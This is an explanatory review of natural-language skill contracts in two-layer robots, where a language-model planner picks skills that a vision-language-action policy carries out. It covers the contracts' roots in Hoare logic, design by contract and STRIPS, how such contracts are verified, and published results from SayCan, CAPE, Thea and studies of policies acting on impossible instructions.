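# Natural-language contracts between language-model planners and robot skills, and whether they can be verified

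## What a skill contract says and what it would mean to verify it

In robotics, a natural-language contract is the written description of a robot skill that a planning program relies on when it chooses the robot's next step. Such contracts matter in robots with two layers. In the upper layer, a language model called the planner breaks a task, such as clearing a table, into steps. For each step it picks a skill, a reusable behaviour such as picking up a named object, from a library that lists every skill with a short description. In the lower layer, a controller called the low-level policy turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands while the skill runs. Language models have chosen among robot skills in roughly this way since SayCan, a 2022 Google system. The planner has access only to the description, not to the workings of the policy, so the description serves as a contract.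 It sets out when the planner may use the skill, what the skill will achieve and what it will not do. If the description is wrong, a plan that correctly follows from it can still fail when the robot carries it out.

### The two layers

In many robots the low-level policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 took an image from the robot's camera and a prompt, such as a request to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. It returned numbers that set the gripper's next position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a little, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. In November,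 *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. A planner can call a VLA with an ordinary English sentence, but the sentence is one of several inputs, and nothing in the network's design guarantees that the actions will match it.

Lee recounts that PaLM-E, RT-2's forerunner, worked in two stages. A large model in the cloud wrote commands in English, and a smaller model on the robot turned them into motion. RT-2 removed the smaller model, but many systems of 2026 have two layers again. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. First, developers train VLAs mostly on short recordings, which are easy to collect, so the models handle long tasks badly. Second, training a vision-language model to output actions tends to damage its reasoning. Third, a large planner takes a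 lot of computation to run, so it issues an instruction every few seconds while the VLA acts many times in between. In the paper's experiments, in simulation and on a real robot, a carefully designed hierarchy did substantially better than a VLA alone. *τ0-VLA* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with the upper policy choosing the current subtask and the lower one determining how to carry it out. *HiVLA* (2026) counts this separation as a key technical advantage and treats the planner as an agent that uses tools. Google also offers a separate model for the upper layer, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents as a large advance in orchestrating tools.

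The two layers could exchange code or images of the desired result instead of sentences. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes language as flexible but sometimes ambiguous, code as precise but brittle, and images as detailed but computationally demanding to generate. Developers currently favour language, mainly because it suits the vision-language models they build these systems from.

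### One skill, three contracts

A household robot might have the skill `pick_up_from(cup, table)`, whose shortest contract is "Pick up the cup from the table." A planner can guess from this when the skill is useful, but the contract doesn't specify whether the cup may be full, what happens to the glass next to it, or how long the planner should wait before concluding that something has gone wrong. The table below gives a fuller text alongside a formal version.

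| Part | In words | In formal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition (P) | The cup stands upright on the table, within the arm's reach, and the gripper is empty. | on(cup, table) ∧ upright(cup) ∧ reachable(cup) ∧ empty(gripper) |
| Invariant (I) | The robot spills nothing and touches no other object on the table. | upright(cup) ∧ ¬touching_other |
| Postcondition (Q) | The gripper holds the cup clear of the table. | held(cup) ∧ ¬on(cup, table) |
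| Time budget (b) | Twenty seconds. | 400 control steps, at 20 steps a second |
| Known failures | Wet cups slip from the gripper more often than dry ones. | No formula; one allowance for all failures, e = 0.05 |

The precondition must be true before the skill starts, the invariant throughout its execution, and the postcondition when it ends. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each term such as held(cup) is a predicate, a statement about the world that a program can evaluate as true or false. The last row shows that the formal version leaves out information a planner could use. A planner that reads about wet cups can send the robot for a towel first, but the figure 0.05 covers all causes of failure without distinguishing wet cups from the rest.

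Working systems already contain contracts of this kind, some more complete than others. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes Thea, software that lets a language model operate a robot by calling tools, the paper's term for skills. The file for the tool `pick_up` specifies when to use it, when not to use it and what must be ready beforehand. It also includes a postcondition, a few sentences describing how the world should look after a successful call. Thea gives the postcondition only to a separate evaluator, not to the planner. *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots, lists each skill's intended effects and its preconditions, which cover what the camera must observe and what the robot's body can reach.

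*Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) includes the policy and an evaluator in its definition of a skill, along with the two conditions, and gives a good reason to keep the description general. A two-finger gripper usually takes an object by the side, and a suction gripper takes it from the top, but both count as "pick" because the object ends up attached to the arm.

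### Where the parts come from

Computer scientists worked out the main parts of such a contract long before robots had language models. In 1969, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. His rule of composition lets a programmer join two programs when the result proved for the first is the precondition of the second. A planner that strings skills together needs the same match between the state one skill leaves behind and the state the next requires. Hoare also pointed out that a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness, and an engineer who replaces a robot's fingers with a suction gripper hopes to do the same with skills. The notation describes results only if the program finishes, so an arm that froze above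 the cup forever would not violate a contract written this way. This is why a skill contract also needs a time budget.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, recast preconditions and postconditions as the duties of two parties, a client and a supplier. His example is a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of no more than five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours but need not accept heavier packages. In software, a broken precondition is a bug in the calling program and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. If the planner calls the cup skill while the gripper holds a spoon, the planner is at fault; if every precondition holds and the arm misses the cup, the policy is at fault. Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule entitles a client who meets the listed conditions to the result and forbids the supplier from adding others. Everyday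 descriptions of skills routinely break this rule because nobody lists every condition. "Pick up the cup", for example, works only if the lights are on and the cup is not too heavy or stuck to the table.

Robot planning developed its own version of the contract. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program represented each action by an operator with a name, preconditions and effects. The effects listed facts to add to the planner's world model and facts to delete from it, and all other facts stayed the same. Nilsson and Fikes told readers to distinguish the operator from its routine, the program that moves the robot. Their warning applies equally to learned skills. If no effect mentions the glass beside the cup, the planner's world model keeps the glass in place even when the arm moves the real one.

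Ghallab, Howe and colleagues presented the Planning Domain Definition Language in *PDDL* (1998) as a common notation for planning operators, for use in a competition between planners. It included an optional field for a condition that must hold throughout an action. *PDDL2.1* extended the language to actions that take time, and it separates conditions that must hold at particular moments of an action from invariants, which must hold throughout it. The invariant in the cup contract comes from that distinction.

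The idea of a skill as a policy with its own beginning and end comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an "option" as a policy together with the set of states in which it may start and a rule for stopping. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. An option may also stop because its time has run out, or because something unexpected has carried the policy outside the states it was designed for, so stopping does not show that a skill has succeeded. Hu and colleagues describe the two-layer robots of 2026 in these terms, with the planner choosing among options and the VLA as the policy inside each one.

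### When a skill satisfies its contract

A low-level policy satisfies its contract if, from every state that meets the precondition P, with probability at least 1 − e, the execution keeps the invariant I and reaches the postcondition Q within b steps. With s(t) for the state of the world after t control steps, the definition is:

> For every s(0) in which P holds: Pr[ the skill ends at some t ≤ b, Q holds in s(t), and I holds in s(0), …, s(t) ] ≥ 1 − e

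The contract requires a result only from states that satisfy P, but it requires that result from every such state. Suppose the robot lifts dry cups 99 per cent of the time and wet cups 70 per cent of the time, and one cup in ten is wet. The average success rate is about 96 per cent, but the skill still breaks a contract with e = 0.05, because a wet cup on the table meets the precondition and the robot drops it three times in ten. An engineer can repair the contract by adding dry(cup) to P or by raising e to 0.3. Meyer described the same trade-off in software, where a stronger precondition leaves the routine with fewer cases to handle but gives the caller more to ensure. Here the caller is the planner, and if dry(cup) is added to P, it must arrange for someone to dry a wet cup before using the skill.

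The invariant I must hold at every step, including the first, so a run that ends with the cup in the gripper and a toppled glass beside it counts as a failure. The postcondition Q must hold in the state where the skill stops, so a run also fails if the gripper lifts the cup and then drops it.

The budget b closes the gap in Hoare's notation, because a policy that never finishes now counts as a failure. Choosing its value is hard. Hu and colleagues compared three rules for handing control back to the planner: a fixed interval, a detector that judges whether the instruction has succeeded, and the planner's prediction of how long the skill will take. The prediction did worst, probably because a VLA behaves too randomly for its running time to be predictable. The detector did consistently well, but in that experiment it could read the simulator's internal state, which isn't available in a real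 kitchen.

That randomness is also why the contract allows a share e of runs to fail. Two runs from the same state can differ because of sampling inside the neural network, sensor noise, or disturbances during the run. Wang and colleagues contrast this with software such as a text-search command, which does exactly what its description says on every call. The description of a tool that wraps a policy, they write, "promises only a tendency". The contract uses e to specify how strong that tendency must be.

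### Three links between the words and the motion

In the definition, P, I and Q are facts about the world, but the planner works from words and the robot from sensor readings. Three links connect the sentence in the skill library to the movement of the arm, and any one can fail while the other two hold.

The translation link is the step from the contract's words to formal conditions. It fails when the formula does not mean what the sentence meant. In the cup contract, "spills nothing" became upright(cup). If the cup is full to the brim and the arm accelerates sharply, tea spills over the rim while upright(cup) stays true. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, discuss a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. They note that correct washing motions do not establish that the cup is clean, and that cleanliness needs its own criterion that the robot can observe.

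The grounding link is the step from formal conditions to sensor readings. It fails when a program reports a predicate as true but the predicate is false in the world. For example, a simple program might report held(cup) whenever the gripper has closed and its motor meets resistance, even if the fingers have closed on the rim of a saucer. Gao and colleagues note more generally that closure of the gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp.

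Judging from camera images helps, but errors remain. Wang and colleagues tested Thea's evaluator, a vision-language model, on 90 moments from robot runs: 30 after a success, 30 after a failure and 30 with the action still under way. Its average accuracy was 93.3 per cent, and all its errors were false successes. It judged two of the failures and four of the unfinished actions to be successes. Such mistakes also affect the plan. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), the planner treats running estimates of the predicates as the current state of the world and uses them to decide whether a skill has had its effect and what to do next.

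The behaviour link is the step from the conditions to what the policy does, and it fails when the robot does not bring about or respect those conditions. For example, the formula and the sensors may both be right, but the arm knocks a neighbouring glass off the table on its way to the cup. The same gap existed between a STRIPS operator and its routine, and it is wider now that the routine is often a neural network instead of hand-written code. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) documents a less visible failure in a hierarchy adapted from π0.5, a widely used VLA. The planner passes down waypoints instead of sentences, and the lower network made too little use of them when it generated actions, so a good plan influenced the motion less than the design assumed.

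Methods for checking skills usually check one link and assume the others hold. A program that monitors held(cup) can detect a bad grasp only if the predicate correctly reflects whether the robot is holding the cup, and detecting the bad grasp is useful only if the user wanted the robot to hold the cup.

### Four things called verification

Engineers use "verification" for activities that support very different claims. The most familiar is testing, which means running the skill and recording what happens. Wang and colleagues, for instance, ran each of their competing systems 20 times on putting one object from a tabletop into a basket. Trials like these establish what happened from the starting positions the experimenters chose. According to Hoare, programmers conclude more than this from their tests, believing that a program will always work once it has worked on a reasonably wide variety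 of cases.

Random trials can replace that belief with a statistical bound on the failure rate. If engineers draw starting states at random and the cup skill succeeds 20 times out of 20, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 14 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the 5 per cent in the cup contract, they need 59 successes in a row, and for 1 per cent they need 299. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the robot will meet the same mix of cups in its future kitchen as in the laboratory. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across starting states, whereas the contract covers every state in P. The skill that drops three wet cups in ten fails only about 4 per cent of the time overall, so it could pass such a test and still break its contract.

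A proof about a model covers every possible run of that model. *VASO* (2026) gives skills a form that suits such proofs. Each skill carries rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states, such as "always" and "eventually". It also carries a template for plans in plain text and a labelling function that ties the skill to the propositions in the rules. A model checker can check such rules by searching every run of a formal model for one that breaks them, which it returns as a counterexample. The result applies to the robot only as far as the model matches the robot. Hoare had the same reservation about his proofs, which hold if the computer obeys the axioms. He expected that careful work on programs, compilers and circuits would leave only the reliability of the electronics in doubt. For the cup skill, the axioms would have to cover wet china,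 a cluttered table and the output of a neural network, which are much harder to describe precisely than integer arithmetic.

The remaining activity is checking during execution. Meyer's assertions could already run alongside a program and expose bugs as they occurred. In a robot, a program called a monitor judges whether a condition holds and can stop or redirect the robot. *FEIJOA* uses a judge that compares the updated camera view with the skill's intended outcome. Thea calls its evaluator automatically after every manipulation. For VLAs, which according to Wang and colleagues do not signal when they have finished, the evaluator also judges the run at intervals, with a step budget as a fallback.

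A check of this kind applies to one run and is only as reliable as its grounding link, but it can still make the robot more dependable than its individual skills. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a five-step task succeeds about a third of the time without checks. With an evaluator that is right 93 per cent of the time and up to five attempts at each step, the figure rises to 91 per cent. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and they concede that a robot that repeats the same action may repeat its mistake. Retrying also helps only with postconditions. A robot that has missed the cup can reach for it again, but if its arm has knocked the glass off the table, the invariant has failed for that run and retrying cannot restore it.

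## How a language-model planner chooses a skill from its description

The planner has to choose a skill before the robot starts to move, when a monitor can't yet check how the skill is performing. It bases the choice on the skill's description and whatever the system supplies about the current state of the world. In 2022, planners received a label of a few words and an estimated chance of success. In 2026, they usually receive a paragraph of documentation, a list of typed parameters, and an error message when a call fails.

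### SayCan: a label and a chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan because language models tend to generate steps that a robot cannot take. For example, when prompted for how a robot would bring someone an apple, a model may suggest buying one at a nearby store. SayCan therefore keeps a fixed list of skill labels and uses the model only to score how likely each label is as the next line of the plan.

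Every skill on the list has a policy, a short label such as "pick up the can", and a value function, which estimates from the current state how likely the skill is to succeed. Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a run that carried out the command and 0 for any other. Three people watched a video of each run, and two of them had to agree that it was a success. SayCan then works through a loop:

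1. The language model gives each label a probability, based on the instruction and the steps chosen so far.
2. The value function gives each skill a probability of success from the current state.
3. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.
4. It adds that skill's label to the prompt and starts again, until the label "done" wins.

> score of a skill = p(label | instruction, earlier steps) × p(success | current state, label)

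The product rests on the assumption that a skill that succeeds advances the task with the probability the language model assigned to its label, and that a skill that fails does not advance it. The calculation ignores harm, so a failed attempt that breaks the cup counts the same as one that leaves it standing. The label's wording also affects the score. A language model's probability for a phrase is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, so a longer or less common label for the same skill will tend to score lower.

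Suppose a user asks for the cup while the robot is in the hallway and the cup is on the kitchen table. With three skills and invented numbers, the first round looks like this:

| Skill label | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the table | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Pick up the towel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The language model scores "pick up the cup" highest, since it is closest to the request, but the value function gives it almost no chance of succeeding from the hallway, so the robot goes to the table. In the next round, the prompt includes "go to the table", and the cup is within reach. If the language model and the value function now both give "pick up the cup" 0.85, the product is 0.72 and the robot picks it up.

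If a poster of a cup hangs in the hallway, the value function might wrongly put the chance of picking up the cup at 0.60 instead of 0.05. The product becomes 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, which exceeds 0.27, so the arm reaches for a cup that isn't there. Any estimate above 0.45 would have had the same effect. SayCan then adds the skill's label to the prompt whether or not the skill worked, so the language model continues the plan as if the robot had picked up the cup. Only the value function, which made the original error, still responds to the real state of the hallway.

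In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues measured how errors in success estimates affect SayCan's plans in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks. They set the error rate at about 6 per cent because, in SayCan's published results, at least 16 per cent of plans failed and 35 per cent of those failures came from the success estimates. Human judges rated 28.89 per cent of SayCan's plans correct when the estimates were perfect, and 22.59 per cent when each estimate had a 6 per cent chance of error.

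In the terms of the cup contract, the value function combines the precondition and the allowance for failure into one number. A low number doesn't distinguish a cup that is out of reach from a gripper that is full, so the planner has no basis for choosing a step that would remove the obstacle. The number may also describe a different policy from the one that moves the arm. Ahn and colleagues found that policies trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, but they took the estimates from reinforcement learning in either case. The estimates still nearly doubled performance on 101 tasks with a real robot, compared with planners that lacked them.

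SayCan evaluates only the next skill, whereas Text2Motion (2023) also checks whether a whole sequence of skills is feasible. SayCan also scores every label at every step, which gets slow as the library grows. Ahn and colleagues' library had 551 skills, but VirtualHome has more than 50,000 action-object combinations, and Raman and colleagues had to cut the list to at most 1,500 before SayCan could score it.

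### From scores to calls

Most later planners write the skill's name and arguments themselves, and other software interprets the result. In *Lifelong Robot Learning with Human Assisted Language Planners*, Parakh, Fong and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 each skill as a Python function. The model received the function's name and parameters, a docstring (a short explanation at the top of a function), some examples of its use and a description of the scene in words. The grasp detector and motion planning that the function relied on were hidden from the model.

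In one test, researchers asked a robot to grasp a mug by the handle, and the planner called `pick`. The arm took the mug by the rim because the detector proposed most of its grasps there. The call was valid and the robot picked up the mug, but `pick` had no way to specify where to hold it. The function's return signal covered only errors in running the code, so a person had to tell the planner what had happened. The planner then asked for a new skill, `pick_mug_by_handle`, which the researchers taught the robot with five demonstrations.

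Tool calls add a schema, a machine-readable list of a skill's parameters and their types. Software can check a call against it before the robot moves. In Thea, a system by Wang and colleagues, the planner reads each tool's name, description and schema. The description covers the preconditions, the characteristics of the policy behind the tool, and what to try if it fails. The planner makes one call per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. The immediate result may be only an identification number for the run. The evaluator later gives more useful feedback, such as that the robot is too far from the target to grasp it.

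The planner cannot see the policy or the postcondition. Engineers can therefore restart or upgrade a policy without changing anything the planner reads. This makes the system easy to maintain, but a description written for the old policy stays in place even if the new one behaves differently. Thea partly remedies this by adding lessons from past runs to the descriptions. At the end of each task, a language model extracts lessons about individual tools from the record. The software keeps those that score above a confidence threshold and adds a summary to the tool's description. One lesson for opening a drawer is to move forward before trying again if no gap has appeared. The description then reflects past runs as well as the developer's intentions, though the lessons may be wrong if the model misreads the record.

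Long instructions take up space in a model's context, the text it can consider at one time, so Thea also stores some knowledge in files that the planner opens on demand. One file contains rules for tidying a desk, including what to remove and what to leave. The planner always has each file's name and a brief description, which together take up a few dozen tokens. It loads the rest only if it judges that the task matches the description. A file's instructions therefore affect the plan only if the description leads the planner to open the file.

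Some systems have no skill library, and the planner writes its own instructions for a VLA. In Hi Robot, which Physical Intelligence published in 2025, a vision-language model turns the user's request and the camera images into short commands, and a VLA carries them out. π0.5, from the same company, uses one network to write the next subtask in words and then produce the actions for it. In both systems, the planner's sentence is the whole contract. Developers train the model on examples of suitable commands, so whatever it has learned about the robot's abilities is in its weights rather than in written preconditions that a person or a program could check. Other developers have instead tied typed calls to a motion planner, which checks whether the arm can make the movement.

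### What a fuller description buys

Parakh and colleagues tested directly how much a docstring helps. Without using a robot, they gave GPT-4 handwritten scene descriptions, a task and a set of functions, and a person marked the code it produced. In one set of tasks, the library contained a skill from an earlier session, and the planner had to judge whether to use it. GPT-4 got this right in 50 per cent of cases when it had only the skill's name, and in 75 per cent when it also had a docstring.

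The remaining mistakes were obvious. GPT-4 called `side_pick_bottle` for a bottle that, according to the scene description, could not be reached from the side. It also requested new skills that were already in the library, sometimes under a slightly different name. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 wrote the docstrings itself, describing each new skill when it requested it, before anybody had demonstrated the skill. The docstring therefore records what the planner requested, and a test without a robot cannot show whether the arm learned to do it.

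CAPE instead supplies a precondition only after the planner has violated it. When the planner proposes a step that is impossible in the current state, the software adds an error message to the prompt and asks for a correction. In a demonstration with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, the task was to prepare for a run. The planner proposed walking to the shoes, received the error "I am sitting down", and added "Stand up" before that step.

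The best version of CAPE produced correct plans for 49.63 per cent of VirtualHome tasks, against 28.89 per cent for SayCan with perfect success estimates. Raman and colleagues tested the planners on 100 kinds of task in seven simulated homes. For half of the tasks, five people judged whether each plan would achieve its goal, seeing the plan only as far as its steps could be carried out.

| Planner | Plans judged correct |
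|---|---|
| SayCan, perfect success estimates | 28.89% |
| No feedback after a failed step | 38.15% |
| Told only that the task failed | 41.11% |
| Told which action failed | 42.22% |
| Told which action failed and which precondition was false | 42.59% |
| The same, with three worked examples of corrections | 47.04% |
| The same, with a new scoring rule but no examples | 48.52% |
| The same, with both | 49.63% |

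Naming the precondition as well as the action added less than half a percentage point over naming the action alone. The worked examples helped more, and so did the new scoring rule, which matches the planner's free wording to one of the available actions. SayCan's weak result also accounts for a large part of the gap between it and CAPE. SayCan did worse than a planner with no feedback, even though every step it proposed was possible. Raman and colleagues explain that the success estimates ruled out so many actions that the most likely remaining action often did nothing to remove the real obstacle. SayCan also chose from the shortened list.

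The named precondition made more difference on the Spot robot, where it raised correct plans from 20.00 to 31.67 per cent. That result covers only six tasks in two rooms, and the judges often disagreed. CAPE also assumes that every skill works whenever its preconditions hold, so its results apply to planning with a correct contract and don't show what happens when a skill fails despite this.

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), the planner is a coding agent. It writes a complete robot program out of skills, runs it in a simulator, reads a report and revises the program. The general library has 30 skills, and the file for each one covers when the skill applies, what inputs it needs and which named exits it has. Exits are the ways a skill can end, which can include ending without doing the job. For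 example, a skill that proposes grasps can exit without proposing one because the object is wider than the gripper opens, and the program can then send the robot to a different skill. A planner can't get this kind of information from SayCan's single number.

Chen and colleagues varied the agents' access to this library. Some could read the documentation and source code of every general skill. Others could read the documentation and call the skills but not see the code, so they had to rely on the written contract. Another group had no skill library and worked from basic tools, such as finding an object in an image or planning a path. Across the two restricted groups, trial runs crashed 7.4 times per 100 agent sessions. The rate was 3.6 in the study's comparison of language models, where agents could read all the code, though those figures cover ten different agent set-ups. Agents in the restricted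 groups repaired every crash after seeing the error message.

Failures without an error message were harder to remove. When the restricted groups' final programs failed to handle an object, 69 per cent of the failures were in placement or insertion. Across the whole study, in 93 per cent of placement and insertion failures, the program ran to the end without reporting an error even though the object was in the wrong place. In the group with only basic tools, the cable-routing programs never found the cable in the camera image during the final tests.

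Good documentation did not produce good first attempts either. With the general library and its source code, the first programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3 per cent of the time. In a separate part of the study, where the agents also had scripts that human experts had written for the same tasks, the same model succeeded 45 per cent of the time. The agents could copy those scripts, so the difference is weak evidence about the quality of the descriptions. It does show that 30 well-documented general skills are far from a working solution to a precise task such as inserting a USB plug.

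Dividing a program into named skills helped more with finding faults. From the same 3 per cent success rate, agents reached 25 per cent with reports on each run as a whole, 36 per cent with reports on every motion, and 52 per cent with reports on every skill. When the task was to hang a wrench on a hook, agents given only whole-run reports kept changing the final reach, but the mistake was an earlier estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Reports on each skill exposed the bad estimate, and success on this task rose from 7 to 90 per cent. These reports drew on the simulator's exact record of every object.

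The agents that improved most also relied less on the library. Opus 5 wrote 24 per cent of the lines in its first programs from scratch, while the four models that improved least wrote 4 to 7 per cent. Writing new code is good for performance, but it weakens the library as a set of contracts because the new code has no tested description.

### Fetching the contract from the robot

In most of these systems, someone has to write down in advance what the robot can do, which is difficult if the robot runs a manufacturer's software that the prompt's author cannot inspect. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the robot supplies the contract instead. The planner produces a behaviour tree, a tree-shaped program whose leaves are skills and whose branches determine the order in which they run. A "sequence" branch runs its skills one after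 another, and a "selector" tries alternatives until one works.

The planner first asks a server on the robot for the skills and their parameters, the kinds of branch it may use, and optional templates for common patterns, such as searching several places for an object. It can also get a list of named rooms and objects. It uses this information to write a tree, which it sends back. Before the robot moves, its software checks that the tree is well formed and uses only permitted kinds of branch, that every skill in it exists, and that the parameters have the right types. If a check fails, the planner receives the specific error and may try again, up to five times in the experiments.

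The checks stop a tree from running if it calls a skill the robot does not have or gives a skill the wrong kind of parameter. On 60 simulated tasks without templates, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote a valid tree on the first attempt 59 times, and the smaller open model Gemma 4 did so 51 times. But validity was a poor predictor of success. Sonnet's trees completed 56 of the tasks and Gemma's only 30. With templates, Sonnet's trees completed 58 and Gemma's 50, mostly because Gemma no longer had to work out how to search one place and then try the next if that failed.

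In five of Gemma's 30 failures without templates, it never produced a valid tree. In another 22, the tree passed the checks but failed while running, and in the remaining three it ran to the end without achieving the goal. In a typical fault, the robot tried to grasp something while already holding an object. The software checks names, types and structure, but not whether the gripper will be empty when the tree reaches that skill. A precondition in the contract therefore prevents this fault only if the planner takes account of it.

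The simulated skills were deterministic, so these failures all came from planning. The experiment did not test how the system would cope with a skill that behaves differently from its description, and the checks would not detect such a skill. The researchers also ran 14 tasks on a real wheeled robot, using navigation software that neither the user nor the planner could inspect, and judged the results by watching. Most runs succeeded, but in one the user asked the robot to pan back and forth and the tree made it spin continuously. The robot accepted the tree because spinning was a real skill and its parameters were valid.

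A similar problem appeared when Salfity and colleagues asked for things that no skill could do. Out of ten such requests in simulation, Sonnet refused seven and Gemma five. On the real robot, each model refused seven. In most of the other cases, the planner wrote a valid tree for a similar task that was possible. For example, when asked to call the elevator, it might have the robot drive there and wait. This is a failure of the translation link, since the tree satisfies the robot's contract but does not do what the user asked. The researchers suggest that the simulated robot's larger range of skills gave the models more to improvise with. If so, adding skills to a library could make refusals rarer even for requests that the robot still cannot fulfil.

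### Contract and advice

The gripper example shows that a contract can contain a rule that nothing enforces. Wang and colleagues build Thea around the difference between stating a rule and enforcing it. They describe a tool as a contract because a call to it passes through checks that the planner cannot skip. A text file that the planner opens on demand, which they call a "skill", is advice that the planner may or may not follow. In their design, anything that moves the robot has to be a tool, because if a file merely explained how to operate a gripper, there would be no call to check.

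Rules about one tool go into its description. Rules that the planner must never be trusted to follow go into hooks, which are small programs that run before or after a call. One hook measures the distance to nearby obstacles just before the robot's base moves, and can block or shorten the movement whatever the planner has asked for. Another hook automatically calls the evaluator. House rules and the operating instructions for a particular appliance are given to the planner as advice and are not enforced by hooks.

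By this standard, much of a tool's own description is also advice. The description of a picking tool may require an empty gripper, but the planner can ignore that requirement, because the schema checks only the form of the arguments and the evaluator runs after the attempt. To make the requirement binding, an engineer has to write a hook that reads the gripper's state and blocks the call if the gripper isn't empty. Some parts of the cup contract are easier to enforce than others. A program can check for an empty gripper with one sensor reading and enforce the 20-second limit with a clock, but "touches no other object" would need a check that runs throughout the movement. The remark that wet cups slip more often can only be advice.

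### When the planner steers the arm itself

All these designs assume that a language model does better with named skills than without them. That was a safe assumption when models could not control a robot arm, but in October 2026 a small test gave reason to doubt it. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. Toropov published the results on the blog of Toloka, which sells datasets and other services to AI developers.

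Astra was tested on two tasks, each with 20 fixed scenes. The easier task was to put a single object into a single container. The harder one was to find a named object among three and put it into the correct one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 25 per cent of the easier scenes when it chose among predefined motions from text descriptions, and in 90 per cent of the harder scenes when it steered the arm directly from camera images. In another set-up, Astra wrote a conventional control program that detected objects and planned movements, which succeeded in 60 per cent of the easier scenes and 30 per cent of the harder ones.

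The 25 and 90 per cent come from different tests, so the size of the gap means little. Its direction is clear, though, because direct steering did better despite having the harder task. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the robot attempted each scene once, it succeeded in 5 of 20 scenes in one test and 18 of 20 in the other, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 9 to 49 per cent and 68 to 99 per cent.

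The cause of the difference is less clear. A planner that chooses among predefined motions would score low if the motions were poor, however well it chose. Toropov says the conventional program was good at identifying the right object but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because someone has to anticipate every case in advance. A fixed set of motions has the same weakness. If this explains the difference, the test is evidence against small, rigid libraries more than against contracts as such, and a planner that called a capable VLA might have done much better.

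Each attempt at direct steering cost about $5, and the set-up needed adjustments because the model responds slowly. Direct steering also removes the calls to which Thea attaches its checks. An evaluator could still judge whether the object had ended up in the right container, but would have no preconditions to test before each movement and no stated result to compare it with afterwards.

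## How learned skills depart from their descriptions

A planner's request for the cup rather than the towel is useful only if the words change what the arm does. Most tests of this use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks on which developers train and compare VLAs. Leading models succeed in well over 90 per cent of runs on its standard suites, but in those runs the robot starts from a familiar scene and receives the exact sentence paired with that scene in training. Several groups have recently kept the scenes and changed the sentences, and the models did much worse.

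### When the precondition is false

If there is no cup on the table, the precondition of "pick up the cup" is false, so the policy can do anything without breaking its contract. Most people who read the description would still expect the arm to stay where it is.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They used LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks in one simulated kitchen, such as opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting a bowl on a plate. They tested six checkpoints, or saved versions of trained models, from five model families. For each instruction, they ran a checkpoint once from each of the same 200 starting arrangements of the kitchen. Software checked after every step whether any of the ten tasks was complete. A run counted as holding still only if the arm moved less than 5 centimetres, touched nothing and completed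 no task.

| Instruction | Example | Checkpoints tested | Runs that completed one of the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene's own task | "put the bowl on the plate" | 6 | 75.5–96.5% |
| Another of the ten tasks | "turn on the stove" | 2 | 93–96% |
| An impossible action | "eat the cream cheese" | 2 | 61–73% |
| An absent object | "open the refrigerator door" | 1 | 63.5% |
| Nonsense | "xxx" | 6 | 1–86.5% |
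| No instruction | (empty) | 6 | 2.5–94% |

Two checkpoints of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 received impossible instructions, which named objects that were in the kitchen but asked for things the robot could not do, such as painting the cabinet red. They moved the arm in all 400 of these runs and usually completed some other task. The checkpoints did respond to language, because they carried out a different valid instruction in 92 and 96 per cent of runs. Jang and colleagues conclude that the instruction determines which task the robot does but not whether it starts.

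Without a usable instruction, each checkpoint tended to perform one or two particular tasks. π0.5, for example, put the bowl on the plate in 119 of its 200 runs with no instruction. SmolVLA, a small open model, has the lowest figures in the table, but it acted without an instruction as readily as the others. In its 200 runs with no instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 and rarely finished any task.

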